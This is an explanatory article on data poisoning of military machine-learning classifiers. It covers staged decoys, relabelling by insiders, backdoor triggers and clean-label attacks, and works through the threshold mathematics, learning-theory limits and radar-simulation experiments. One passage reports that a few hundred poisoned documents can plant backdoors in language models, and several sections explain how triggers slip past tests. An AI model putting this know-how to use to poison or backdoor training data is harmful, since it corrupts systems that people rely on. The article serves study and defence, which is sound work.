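# Data poisoning of military machine-learning training sets

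## How a military classifier is trained and where false data can enter

Data poisoning means deliberately causing a machine-learning model to train on false or manipulated examples so that it makes mistakes in later use. In military use the model is often a classifier, a program that assigns an input such as a photograph or radar return to a class such as "tank", "truck", "launcher" or "nothing of interest". Armed forces want classifiers because their satellites and drones collect far more imagery than analysts can look at. The training software works out which patterns go with each label from labelled examples, not from a programmed description of a tank, and it cannot independently check whether a label is true.

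An opponent can get false data into a military training set in two ways. In cyber-injected poisoning, someone gains access to the dataset, its labels or its supply chain and changes them. In deception-driven poisoning, the opponent stages or plants what the victim observes, so that the victim collects false examples itself and labels them in good faith. There is no confirmed public case of either in a military training set. What is known about these vulnerabilities comes from engineering surveys, statements by officials and worked hypotheticals, which are good evidence of where false data could get in but don't show how often it has.

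### From collection to live updating

A model meant to find mobile missile launchers in aerial photographs and radar images might be trained on images from the air force's own aircraft and satellites, commercial imagery companies and allies, and perhaps some ground photographs from agents or the internet. The army that owns the launchers also influences the data, because it decides what stands in the open when a satellite passes. Nick Starck, David Bierbrauer and Paul Maxwell of the US Army Cyber Institute describe a similar hypothetical model, for armoured vehicles, in an article for the Modern War Institute. They note that developers need images of each vehicle in varied light, from different angles and in infrared as well as daylight, which adds up to more images than analysts can verify.

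Military developers can have a great deal of imagery but few examples of the targets they want to find. When Marcum, Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri trained networks in 2017 to find Chinese surface-to-air missile sites, they had fewer than 100 positive examples. One network averaged 98.2 percent accuracy on the Chinese sites, and the team then ran it over about 19.6 million image tiles of south-eastern China. Developers short of examples tend to use other people's data and models. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes military developers adopting the civilian practice of building on very large open datasets and pretrained models, because working without them is extremely slow and sometimes impossible. Anyone who contributes to those collections, or controls a server that hosts part of them, becomes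 a supplier to the military model. MaryAnne Fields, a programme manager at the US Army Research Office, told FedScoop that a large database also gives the adversary an opening.

Next, someone has to label the launchers. Todd Myers of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, told Breaking Defense that "even Google doesn't have enough labeled training data". Labels may come from intelligence analysts, contractors or, for unclassified material, paid online crowd workers. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, warns that a malicious annotator can hide false labels among honest ones. The memorandum cites survey research in which 25 to 35 percent of responses on Amazon's crowd-work platform looked suspicious or unreliable, and infers that 3 to 5 percent of annotators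 acting together could alter a model's behaviour. That estimate is extrapolated from careless survey-takers and may not apply to vetted analysts. But even an honest, vetted analyst can add a false label by mistaking a good decoy for a launcher.

When developers have too few real pictures, they add synthetic data, which comes from a simulation or a generative model instead of a sensor. *Change Detection in Satellite Imagery With Region Proposal Networks* describes DIRSIG, an image simulator that can produce unlimited training pictures from 3D models and match them to a particular satellite's sensor. Martinson (2021), in *Training Rare Object Detection in Satellite Imagery With Synthetic GAN*, started with as few as six or ten labelled images of an object and supplemented them with 3D models, which a generative network then made more realistic. Labels on simulated images describe the 3D model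 exactly, even if the model is wrong. If its builders took a launcher's dimensions or heat pattern from a staged display or a forged manual, the simulator would copy the mistake into every picture. Hershkovitz also raises the possibility of tampering, in which a compromised synthetic-data company ships the same skewed dataset to several customers.

In training proper, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, until the model's answers agree with the labels as closely as possible. Let D be the clean examples and Dₚ the false ones. The algorithm receives only the union of the two, D′ = D ∪ Dₚ, and searches for parameters θ that make the total error small:

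minimise over θ: Σ L(f_θ(x), y), summed over every pair (x, y) in D′

Here x is an image, y its label, f_θ(x) the model's output and L a penalty for disagreement between the output and the label. The penalty is the same whether the label is true or false. The poison rate, p = |Dₚ| / |D′|, is the false share of the whole dataset, and it can understate the effect of poisoning when the class of interest is small. Ten decoys in a dataset of 10,000 images give a poison rate of 0.1 percent, but if only 100 of those images are labelled as launchers, the decoys make up 10 percent of the launcher examples.

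Who could interfere at this stage depends on who does the work. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, distinguishes three arrangements. A developer who trains a model from scratch controls the process but may have gathered the data from compromised sources. A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained model trains only the final classifying part, and so also depends on whoever made the rest. A customer who outsources training has an outside firm run the whole procedure, and can do little more than check the finished model's accuracy. In the United States, the NGA has been responsible for producing computer-vision models for Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known image-recognition programme, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Keeping that work in a government agency reduces the risk from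 outsourcing, but not the risk from data gathered from outside sources.

The developers then test the model on images they held back from training, and if it passes, the force deploys it. In the next stage, live updating, the force retrains or adjusts the model with data from operations. Deborah Frincke, then research director of the US National Security Agency, described one form of this at the conference where Myers spoke, in which analysts give each output a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and the votes become further training data. *Towards a Robust and Trustworthy Machine Learning System Development* (Xiong, Buffett and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Canada's National Research Council, lists retraining among the points open to poisoning. A thumbs-up acts as a label, so it improves the launcher model only if the analyst is better placed to know what an image shows than the people who labelled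 the original images.

### Changing the file or changing the scene

Cyber-injected poisoning requires some level of access. Xiong and colleagues rank an attacker's possible capabilities from weak to strong: reading the training data, injecting new examples, modifying existing ones, and corrupting the logic the system uses to handle them. An attacker who can only read the data cannot poison it, but Brian Sadler of the Army Research Laboratory told Breaking Defense that reading it helps an opponent find the model's blind spots.

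A person with access to a dataset can carry out cyber-injected poisoning without hacking. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the most effective way to deliver poisoned data may be through a covert agent in a foreign laboratory, a university programme, a procurement contractor or a data repository. Such an agent could relabel a folder of launcher images as fuel trucks, perhaps using a password the employer issued. This is still cyber-injected poisoning because the agent alters the dataset after the satellite has recorded the launchers correctly. In principle, an untouched backup or an edit history could expose the change.

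None of those checks would catch deception-driven poisoning, in which the data accurately records a scene the opponent staged, such as a plywood launcher. Every copy of the file matches and every login is legitimate, so the victim would have to doubt the observation itself. Human sources can also introduce false data this way. For example, a double agent may sell a forged technical manual that the buyers themselves add to their dataset as genuine.

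Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell illustrate staging with an army that expects surveillance and paints a red star on the armoured vehicles it thinks are being photographed. The other side's model learns to associate red stars with enemy armour. When war comes, the army removes the stars to make its vehicles harder for the model to detect, or paints stars on civilian vehicles so that the model flags them. They compare this with Operation Quicksilver, in which the Allies invented an army group to mislead German planners before the Normandy landings. In this comparison, the invented army group is the false data and the German assessment is the model's output.

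The example is hypothetical and relies on unstated assumptions. A model will rely on the star only if the star predicts the label about as well as the hull and turret do, so most vehicles in the training images must carry it and few other objects can. The effect would probably be much weaker if the army painted only a third of its tanks, or if ten years of archived imagery already showed its tanks unpainted. The army also cannot see the dataset, so it would not know how strong the effect was.

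### Kinds of poisoning

Cinà and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker wants the finished model to do. Indiscriminate poisoning aims to raise the model's overall error rate. For the launcher model, an attacker might shuffle labels throughout the training set so that the model confuses launchers, lorries and empty clearings. This is the crudest aim and the easiest to notice. Liezenga and colleagues remark that the extensive testing of military systems would reveal even a complete failure on a single class.

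In targeted poisoning, the attacker wants errors on chosen inputs and normal performance elsewhere. Hershkovitz imagines a drone-image model trained on data in which enemy vehicles are labelled "civilian trucks", so that it under-reports threats. A narrower attack would make the launcher model miss one new type of launcher but still recognise all the older ones.

A backdoor is a learned response that makes the model err only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. FedScoop recounts an experiment in which New York University researchers trained a self-driving car's network to read any stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it as a speed-limit sign. Hershkovitz gives the naval example of a satellite-image tool that classes any ship with a certain painted symbol as friendly. Liezenga and colleagues think physical triggers like these, printed and carried into the field, are the most plausible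 form for military use, because strict security should keep an enemy from editing images inside the victim's cameras and networks. Experimenters usually measure targeted and backdoor poisoning by the attack success rate, the share of targeted inputs on which the model makes the error the attacker wanted.

Clean-label poisoning is a method that an attacker can combine with the aims above. The labels look correct to a human checker, and the harm lies in the examples. In a digital version, an intruder subtly alters pictures of real launchers and leaves the label "launcher" unchanged. The attacker then needs access only to the raw images, which Liezenga and colleagues consider more realistic than access to labels, but must keep the alterations effective and invisible. The red star does something similar with paint. Every photograph shows a real armoured vehicle with the right label, so a reviewer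 who checked them all would find no mistake.

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on models that classify whole images. The launcher model's task is harder because it must locate objects in a wide scene before classifying them. Liezenga and colleagues point out that an attacker can therefore also aim to make the model miss objects, detect them in the wrong place, or report so many detections that its output is useless.

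### Poisoning and evasion

An evasion attack fools a model by altering its input at the time of use, leaving the training data untouched. In an example from Starck, Bierbrauer and Maxwell, a model learns to identify tanks from pictures of them in desert camouflage. The enemy then repaints its tanks woodland green and the model misses them, although every training image was genuine. Xiong and colleagues call an attack that works only on what the model is shown after training exploratory, as opposed to a causative attack, which shapes what the model learns.

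Evasion and poisoning are easy to confuse because they can use the same objects. Sadler's example of evasion is tape on a stop sign that makes a machine see a yield sign, which resembles the sticky note in the New York experiment. The tape exploits a weakness already present in an untampered model, while the sticky note works because someone trained the model to respond to it. A backdoor therefore requires action both in training and in the field. Decoys can serve both purposes. An inflatable launcher that draws a missile on the first day of a war is a form of evasion. If satellites had photographed the same inflatable in a field for the training set over the previous three years, it would also have poisoned the data, and the damage may continue after the inflatable is gone.

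### Peacetime data and contaminated tests

Poisoning matters most in the opening days of a war because the model still depends almost entirely on images its builders collected in peacetime. Those images show launchers in garrison, on parade and in exercises, at times and places that the launchers' owner largely chose. Few if any show launchers dispersed, camouflaged and firing.

That gap lowers accuracy even when nobody has tampered with the data. In 2021 the US Air Force tested an experimental target-recognition program trained on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. Given data from another sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles, it was right about 25 percent of the time while reporting 90 percent confidence, as Major General Daniel Simpson recounted in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Engineers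 call this mismatch between training data and data in use a distribution shift. Maven shows the same weakness on a larger scale. Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024, and that Air Force Times repeats, put its accuracy at roughly 60 percent overall, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Newer models may well do better. Distribution shift still makes poisoning hard to detect, because a force whose classifier fails in the first week can explain the failure without suspecting tampering.

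Testing before the war often cannot catch false data, because a test measures agreement with the test labels, which may also be wrong. Suppose 30 of the 100 "launchers" in the test set are decoys that the analysts mistook for real ones. A model that flags all 100 gets a perfect score. A better model that rejects the decoys scores 70, and its developers might try to correct those rejections as if they were errors.

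Kegelmeyer (2017), in *Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning*, showed at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, that false labels can lower a model's accuracy far more than the developer's own check indicates. The experiment used 500 product-inspection records marked pass or fail and a group of decision trees that classify by vote. When Kegelmeyer flipped labels at random, accuracy on a clean test set did not fall noticeably until nearly 200 were wrong, but the developer's check, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data, worsened from the start. Kegelmeyer then flipped the labels of whole groups of similar records. With 100 labels wrong, real accuracy dropped to about 60 percent, while the developer's check still showed about 90 percent.

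Grouping matters because the model's prediction for a record depends on the labels of similar records. If a single false label is surrounded by true ones, the model predicts the true label and the check registers a disagreement. When the similar records are also falsely labelled, the model predicts the false label, and the held-back records contain the same error, so the check finds no disagreement. The experiment used one small dataset with two classes, so its percentages are a poor guide to the size of the effect in image networks. The same mechanism still applies to them, and staged deception tends to produce this pattern. A decoy battery yields many images of the same false object from the same site, and a random split puts some in the training set and the rest in the test set.

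The remedy is a test set with independently verified labels, but these are hard to get for an enemy's launchers. Pointing visual, radar and infrared sensors at one target can expose a decoy that fools any single sensor, as Breaking Defense notes, provided the opponent has not prepared for all of them. The problem is worse for satellite classifiers, in Hershkovitz's assessment, because nobody on the ground can easily check their output, and a poisoned one might run unnoticed for months. A classifier with a backdoor can pass even a correctly labelled test. Hershkovitz suggests triggers that never occur in peacetime, such as a pattern of radio interference found only in combat, and a test set collected before the war would contain no example of one.

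## What the mathematics predicts before and after live updates

A simple calculation shows how false training examples cause a classifier to miss launchers, and how many correct examples are needed to undo the damage. Suppose a sensor measures one number for each vehicle, its signature, such as the strength of its radar return. Truck signatures follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and launcher signatures follow N(2,1). Trucks and launchers are equally common. The classifier estimates each class's mean from labelled examples, sets a threshold halfway between the two means and labels anything above it a launcher. The percentages that follow are based on these assumptions and do not describe any actual military system.

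### How a shifted average hides launchers

With clean data, the threshold is 1. The classifier detects a launcher unless its signature falls more than one standard deviation below the launcher average, so it detects Φ(1) = 84.1 percent of launchers, where Φ(z) is the fraction of a standard normal distribution below z. By symmetry, it also classifies 84 percent of trucks correctly.

Now the opponent stages decoys whose signatures average 5, and they make up a share p of the examples labelled "launcher". Here p counts launcher examples only. If the training set holds as many trucks as launchers, the poison rate of the whole set is half of p. The arithmetic is short:

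estimated launcher mean = (1 − p) × 2 + p × 5 = 2 + 3p

threshold = 1 + 1.5p

launchers detected = Φ(2 − threshold) = Φ(1 − 1.5p)

| p | Threshold | Launchers detected | Trucks classified correctly | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.05 | 1.075 | 82% | 86% | 84% |
| 0.4 | 1.600 | 66% | 95% | 80% |
| 1 | 2.500 | 31% | 99% | 65% |

At p = 0.4 the classifier misses 34 percent of launchers, up from 16 percent, but its overall accuracy drops only four points because the higher threshold also cuts false alarms on trucks from 16 percent to about 5 percent. If launchers were one vehicle in a hundred in the field, overall accuracy would rise from 84 to 94 percent even though the number of missed launchers doubled.

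Small amounts of poison are even harder to notice. At p = 0.05, overall accuracy falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point, although detection falls by about two points. The clean threshold maximizes overall accuracy, so a small shift away from it barely lowers that accuracy. The loss in overall accuracy grows roughly with the square of p, so eight times as much poison causes about sixty times the loss.

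Decoys that exaggerate the launcher's signature raise the threshold, so the classifier misses real launchers. Decoys averaging −1 would lower the threshold. At p = 0.4 they would raise detection to 95 percent, but the classifier would also flag a third of all trucks. An army that wants its launchers to survive would choose the exaggerated decoys, though it might prefer the others if it wants the enemy to waste missiles.

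The case p = 1, in which every launcher example is wrong, is less far-fetched for equipment the opponent can keep out of sight. A force that saves some radar signals for wartime comes close to it without building any decoys.

### How fast correct wartime data repairs the damage

Suppose the war starts with N = 1,000 launcher examples, all false. The force then collects n correct ones and gives each a weight w, so that with w = 10 one wartime example counts as much as ten old ones. The estimated launcher mean is now (5N + 2wn)/(N + wn), which exceeds the true value of 2 by

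error in the mean = 3N / (N + wn)

Half of that error goes into the threshold, so detection is Φ(1 − 1.5N/(N + wn)).

| Correct wartime examples (n) | w = 1 | w = 10 | w = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| 100 | 36% | 60% | 77% |
| 500 | 50% | 77% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 81% | 83% |
| 5,000 | 77% | 83% | 84% |

If the force confirmed 50 launchers a day, equal weighting would bring detection to 50 percent on day 10 and 77 percent on day 100. Giving each confirmed example a weight of 10 would bring detection to 77 percent on day 10. Gains slow as detection rises, and with equal weighting it takes about 8,500 correct examples to pass 80 percent.

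Discarding the peacetime launcher examples, which amounts to giving the new ones infinite weight, would work at once here because 100 correct examples are enough to estimate a single average to within about 0.1. A real image classifier has to learn far more than one average, and 100 pictures would rarely be enough to replace its whole training set. The force would also need a reason to distrust the old data. If only 5 percent of it were false, discarding it would remove 950 good examples along with 50 bad ones.

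### When analysts label only what the model flags

The recovery formula assumes that the new examples are a fair sample of launchers. But analysts short of time will mostly check what the model has already flagged. The launchers it misses then never receive a label, so the new examples overrepresent launchers that are easy to find.

If the threshold is t, the launchers above it have an average signature of

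2 + φ(2 − t) / Φ(2 − t)

where φ is the height of the bell curve. At the poisoned threshold of 2.5, the flagged launchers average 3.14 instead of 2. Suppose the force discards all its false peacetime examples and retrains on these flagged launchers, which analysts have labelled correctly. The new threshold is half of 3.14, or 1.57, and detection jumps from 31 to 67 percent. A second round brings it to 77 percent and a third to 79, where it stalls. At that point the threshold is 1.18 and the flagged launchers average 2.36. Half of 2.36 is 1.18, so retraining returns the same threshold every time.

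More data of the same kind does not help, because the problem is which launchers get labeled. The same procedure would also harm an unpoisoned model, lowering detection from 84 percent at the clean threshold of 1 to the same 79 percent. The fix is to label some launchers that the model did not flag. Analysts could check a random sample of what the model rejected, or use launchers located by other means, such as tracking a missile back to its launch point. Labeling a representative sample of launchers restores detection to 84 percent.

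The five-point loss is specific to these bell curves. It would be larger if the wartime launchers differed more from what the model flags, for example if half had new camouflage and none of those crossed the threshold.

### Limits on accuracy under contaminated data

Learning theory sets limits that apply to every rule, including those that would resist the decoys better than the midpoint does. In the standard model, called malicious noise, an adversary writes each training example with probability η and the rest are genuine. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives the known limit for classifiers that always return the same answer for the same input. The lowest error they can guarantee is about η/(1 − η), which is 5.3 percent when 5 percent of the data is hostile and 25 percent when 20 percent is. If a stronger adversary can look through the finished dataset and choose which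 genuine examples to overwrite, the limit is 2η, or 10 and 40 percent for the same shares of hostile data.

These two adversaries roughly match the two routes into a military dataset. An army that stages decoys mostly adds scenes to what the other side collects, though it can also keep genuine examples out by hiding its real launchers. An intruder in the database can pick the most informative pictures and replace them.

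The limit exists because some poisoned datasets fit two different truths equally well. Suppose vehicles under camouflage nets appear in 10 percent of all scenes, and are either all launchers or all trucks. An intruder who can alter 5 percent of the dataset relabels half of them, so the training set shows an even split between the two classes, whichever is true. A classifier that always gives netted vehicles the same label will then be wrong about all of them in one of the two cases. No amount of data or computing time can overcome this kind of limit, as the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) states for malicious noise.

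Blanc's own contribution is to show how much a classifier gains by answering with probabilities. A classifier that calls netted vehicles launchers half the time is wrong about 5 percent of scenes instead of 10. Answering this way exactly halves the limit against malicious noise. Against an adversary who overwrites examples, it lowers the limit from 2η to 1.5η, and to η if the learner also has a trustworthy collection of unlabelled examples that shows how common each kind of scene is. An air force whose labels have been corrupted may well have such a collection in its raw imagery, but not if its opponent staged the scenes, because then the raw imagery is false too.

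These limits apply to the worst-case learning problem, and many problems are much less vulnerable. In the worked example, p = 0.4 means that a fifth of the whole dataset is false. The malicious-noise limit for that share is a 25 percent error on a task that would otherwise be perfectly learnable, but the decoys added only four points to the overall error, partly because their signatures were believable. With signatures averaging 62 instead of 5, only 5 percent as many decoys would move the threshold as far as p = 1 does in the table, but any basic check for impossible values would reject them.

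Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, analysed nearly the same set-up, with two bell curves and one dividing line. They proved that the worst possible damage depends on how far apart the classes are, how much each one scatters and how extreme a false example may be. The same factors largely explained their results on real datasets. With poison equal to 3 percent of the clean data, the best attacks raised a linear classifier's error by 2.7 percentage points on telling handwritten sixes from nines, which are well separated, and by 31.9 points on the Enron emails, a spam-filtering dataset whose classes lie close together. Filtering out extreme examples lowered the poisoned error on the Enron emails only from 34.8 percent to 28.8 percent.

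For a military classifier, this suggests that poisoning the training data protects a launcher built on a truck chassis more easily than an aircraft carrier, which looks like little else at sea. It also suggests that exaggerating a decoy's signature makes each example do more harm but also makes an analyst more likely to reject it.

### Why one target or a trigger takes less poison

The decoys in the worked example have to outweigh hundreds of genuine launchers in the average. An attacker who cares about only one kind of target can concentrate the poison on that target's examples, which may be a small part of the dataset.

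*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this. If a perfect classifier exists, the best achievable error on a target the attacker has chosen grows in proportion to d × η, where η is the hostile share of the data and d is the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures a classifier's flexibility as the largest number of examples it could label in every possible way. Error rises with d because a flexible classifier treats many kinds of input separately, so only a small part of the dataset bears on any one of them. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) covers the harder case where even the best classifier makes mistakes, as it does with the overlapping trucks and launchers. The extra error then grows with √(dη), which is larger than dη whenever dη is below 1. This result requires a learner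 that makes some random choices, because an attacker can drive the error of a predictable one close to 100 percent with very little poison.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) expresses a similar idea in numbers of images. It proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a given input right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n false ones in a dataset of N. The paper proves this for several cases, including bell-curve classes like those in the worked example. If learning to recognise a camouflaged launcher takes 500 good pictures, a dataset of 10,000 could withstand roughly 20 false ones, up to a constant factor that the conjecture leaves open. If a target takes only 50 pictures to learn, the same dataset could withstand about 200. The rare, well-hidden equipment that an army most wants to protect would therefore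 take the fewest false images to poison.

A backdoor requires even fewer poisoned examples, because the clean data contains no information about the trigger. If the worked example included a second measurement, such as a painted mark that no ordinary vehicle carries, every genuine truck and launcher would score zero on it. Nothing the classifier learned about the mark would then increase its error on the clean examples, so a few false examples could determine how it responds to the mark.

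Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked this out exactly for two bell-curve classes. Accuracy on clean inputs changes only with the square of the poison share, as in the worked example, so a small dose would barely change the result of a routine accuracy test. The attacker can also use less poison by making the trigger stronger. To offset a hundredfold cut in poison, the trigger must be ten times as strong for a linear classifier, but only about three times as strong for a model that learns its own features, as neural networks do. Seddik and Seddik conclude that security audits based on linear models underestimate the danger.

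Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a single false example can be enough to plant a backdoor, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. Their proof covers linear models and a simple type of neural network. It does not address whether a filter would notice the example, which is a large omission for anyone who screens the data.

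Experiments on language models have found that a tiny share of poisoned data can be enough to plant a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, did so with 250 documents in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text, while 100 documents were too few. *SilentCall* (2026) also found that the number of false examples mattered and their share did not, but its threshold was higher. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 examples, even when they made up 49 percent of the data. These results do not contradict the conjecture by Wang and colleagues that the tolerable dose grows with the dataset, because it concerns the best possible defence and these experiments trained models in the ordinary way. Neither figure establishes how many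 false pictures would be needed to poison a military image classifier.

Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about catching triggers. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, they argue that any trigger strong enough to work must leave a statistical trace, and they built a test that finds it. The test looks for changes in a data source that was clean at some earlier point, so it could expose an intruder's edits but not scenes the opponent had staged from the start.

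### When the opponent also manipulates the live data

The calculation so far assumes that the wartime examples are genuine. If a share q of them are decoys averaging 5, retraining pulls the estimated launcher mean towards 2 + 3q instead of 2. With q = 0.2, detection recovers to at most 76 percent, however many examples the force adds and however heavily it weights them.

A high weight also lets the opponent do more damage to a model trained on clean data. Adding 100 wartime examples, including 40 false ones from decoys, to 1,000 clean peacetime examples lowers detection from 84 to 83 percent at w = 1. At w = 50, the weight that repaired the poisoned model in two days, detection falls to 69 percent.

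The same tension appears in research on online learning, in which a model updates as each example arrives. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that keeps a running average of normal network traffic and raises an alarm at anything beyond a fixed distance from it. An attacker can feed it examples just inside that distance to pull the average towards an input that should raise the alarm. If the average includes every example received, each new one counts for less than the last, and i false examples added to n original ones move the average by at most ln(1 + i/n) times the alarm distance. If it includes only the latest n examples, i false ones can move it by i/n times that distance. With n = 1,000, moving the average by three alarm distances takes 3,000 false examples if the detector uses only the latest 1,000, and at least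 19,000 if it uses them all.

Long memory therefore protects a model if its starting data was true, but keeps it in error if that data was false. A force that does not know whether its starting data was true cannot determine from the formula alone how long the memory should be.

Those figures assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a share ν, Kloft and Laskov show that the average movement levels off at ν/(1 − ν) alarm distances, even with limited memory. This limit is a quarter of an alarm distance at ν = 0.2 and one full alarm distance at ν = 0.5. Limiting the share of live data that comes from places the opponent controls may therefore matter more than spotting each decoy. The result assumes that the detector accepts all the honest data, which it might stop doing once the average has moved.

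An attacker who can watch the model respond is more dangerous than one who has to plan in advance. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider an attacker who sees the model after every update and uses what they see to pick the next false example. They derive guaranteed upper limits on the damage and use them to choose safer settings, such as how fast the model learns. An enemy army would rarely see a model's parameters, but it does see which of its decoys draw fire, and could build more of those. The guarantees cover only estimating averages and training linear classifiers, and the paper leaves deep learning to future work.

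### Which assumptions fail for deep networks

Under the midpoint rule, every example shifts a single threshold. A deep network can bend its boundary, so it can treat signatures around 2 and signatures around 5 as two varieties of launcher. The worked example roughly illustrates the difference if the midpoint is replaced with a more flexible rule that compares how densely the truck and launcher examples cluster at each signature value. At p = 0.4, this rule sets the threshold at about 1.26 and detects 77 percent of launchers instead of 66. Recovery is also faster, with detection reaching 74 percent instead of 60 after 1,000 correct examples at equal weight. But at p = 1 both rules detect only 31 percent, because the training data contain no examples of real launchers.

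The midpoint example therefore probably overstates the harm that a moderate number of crude decoys would do to a modern network. Its prediction for p near 1 depends less on the type of classifier. But a network flexible enough to learn a second variety of launcher can also learn a trigger.

The theoretical limits are less informative for large networks. The VC dimension of a network with millions of parameters is so large that d × η exceeds 1 for almost any amount of poison, and the formula for targeted attacks then gives no limit on the error below 100 percent. Real networks usually have much lower error than that, for reasons the formula does not capture. Retraining also seldom means computing a fresh average. Developers often continue from the existing parameters, so the result can depend on the order of the examples and the length of training, neither of which appears in the recovery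 formula.

The formula's most basic prediction, that each correct example reduces the damage, can also fail. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on images of handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7", alongside correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network called only 9.8 percent of them sevens. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, that error rate rose to 60.5 percent, while the network almost never mistook unpatched test images for sevens.

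They attribute this to the first training set, in which the digits 0 to 4 always came with the patch, so the network could not learn which of the two predicted the label "7". Training on the clean images tied the label to the patch. The effect required clean examples that resembled the poisoned ones but lacked the trigger, and wartime images could meet that condition. For example, every staged launcher in the peacetime data might stand beside the same type of support vehicle, while the launchers photographed in combat stand alone. Retraining could then correct how the model classifies a launcher on its own, but also train it to keep making the old mistake whenever the support vehicle is in view.

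## Experiments with synthetic and poisoned training sets

False training examples can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy even when no enemy supplied them. The clearest evidence comes from synthetic aperture radar, in which a moving aircraft or satellite combines many radar echoes into a picture. Armed forces value it because it works at night and through cloud. Flying a radar past enough enemy vehicles is expensive or impossible, so developers often train on simulated images, and every simulation misrepresents something about the target or its surroundings. Training on these images resembles deception-driven poisoning because the developers believe examples that are partly false. Most experiments on deliberate poisoning instead imitate an intruder who edits the training files.

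### The cost of training on simulated radar images

Much of this research uses two datasets, MSTAR and SAMPLE. MSTAR contains real radar images of ten vehicle types, including the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle and the ZIL-131 truck, taken from an aircraft at almost every compass angle. SAMPLE, which the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in 2019, contains about 1,300 pairs of images, each with a real and a simulated picture of the same type of vehicle from the same angle.

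SAMPLE's makers worked hard to match the simulated pictures to the real ones. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* explains that they used photographs and reports from the original flights to position doors, hatches and equipment on each 3D model. This slow work was necessary because the radar's wavelength was about 3 centimetres, so even a small hatch could change the image. The simulated ground is still flat and empty, while real ground has slopes, rocks and plants, and the simulated vehicles have no dents or dirt. *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) adds that the uniform rough surface under every simulated vehicle makes the background visibly different from a real one.

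Networks trained and tested on real MSTAR images classify nearly all of them correctly. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux, 2022) reports that an ordinary network trained on SAMPLE's simulated images classified only 64 percent of the dataset's real images correctly. Techniques that stop a network relying on fine detail, such as adding random noise to the training images, had raised that score to 91 percent, and averaging the answers of several networks had brought it to almost 95 percent.

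Camus and colleagues suspected that the test was too easy and made it slightly harder. SAMPLE's makers had shifted each real image to align the vehicle with its simulated counterpart, which requires already knowing what the vehicle is. Camus and colleagues used the unshifted images and added pictures of other T-72s and BMP-2s with different equipment. The best score dropped from 91 to 49 percent, although three quarters of the simulated training images still came from 3D models that matched the real vehicles. Randomly shifting the training images raised the score to 66 percent.

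The researchers then built a training set closer to what a military force could assemble for an enemy's equipment. They downloaded one 3D model of each MSTAR vehicle from the internet, gave its surfaces generic materials and produced images with MOCEM, a simulator developed for the French defence ministry. The techniques that had done well on SAMPLE scored between 20 and 27 percent on real images, and at most 54 percent with random shifts. Training appeared to go normally every time, so developers would have had no warning before they saw real images.

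Camus and colleagues recovered the most lost accuracy by randomly varying the background, sensor noise and resolution of every training image, and by altering each image slightly in the direction that most confused the network. With a larger network and some averaging, accuracy reached 75 percent.

Better simulation has since narrowed the gap further. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) scored 80.6 percent with MOCEM, 86.4 percent with a newer simulator called Salsa and 87.9 percent with both. They got similar results in a trial with different vehicles and a different radar, where the team that trained the classifier had never seen the test data. This makes it less likely that years of work on MSTAR had just tuned the method to that dataset. On the related task of finding vehicles in a wider scene, *Training Deep Learning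 Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) reports almost 90 percent accuracy on real measurements after training on simulated ones.

A force with some real images can do better than one with none. Good simulated data can cut the number of real images needed by more than half without lowering accuracy. Using generative networks to make simulated radar images more realistic has raised accuracy to almost 95 percent, but the networks need real images to learn from, and Camus and colleagues note that they cannot improve images of a vehicle type absent from their training data. They would therefore not improve simulated images of a new enemy launcher.

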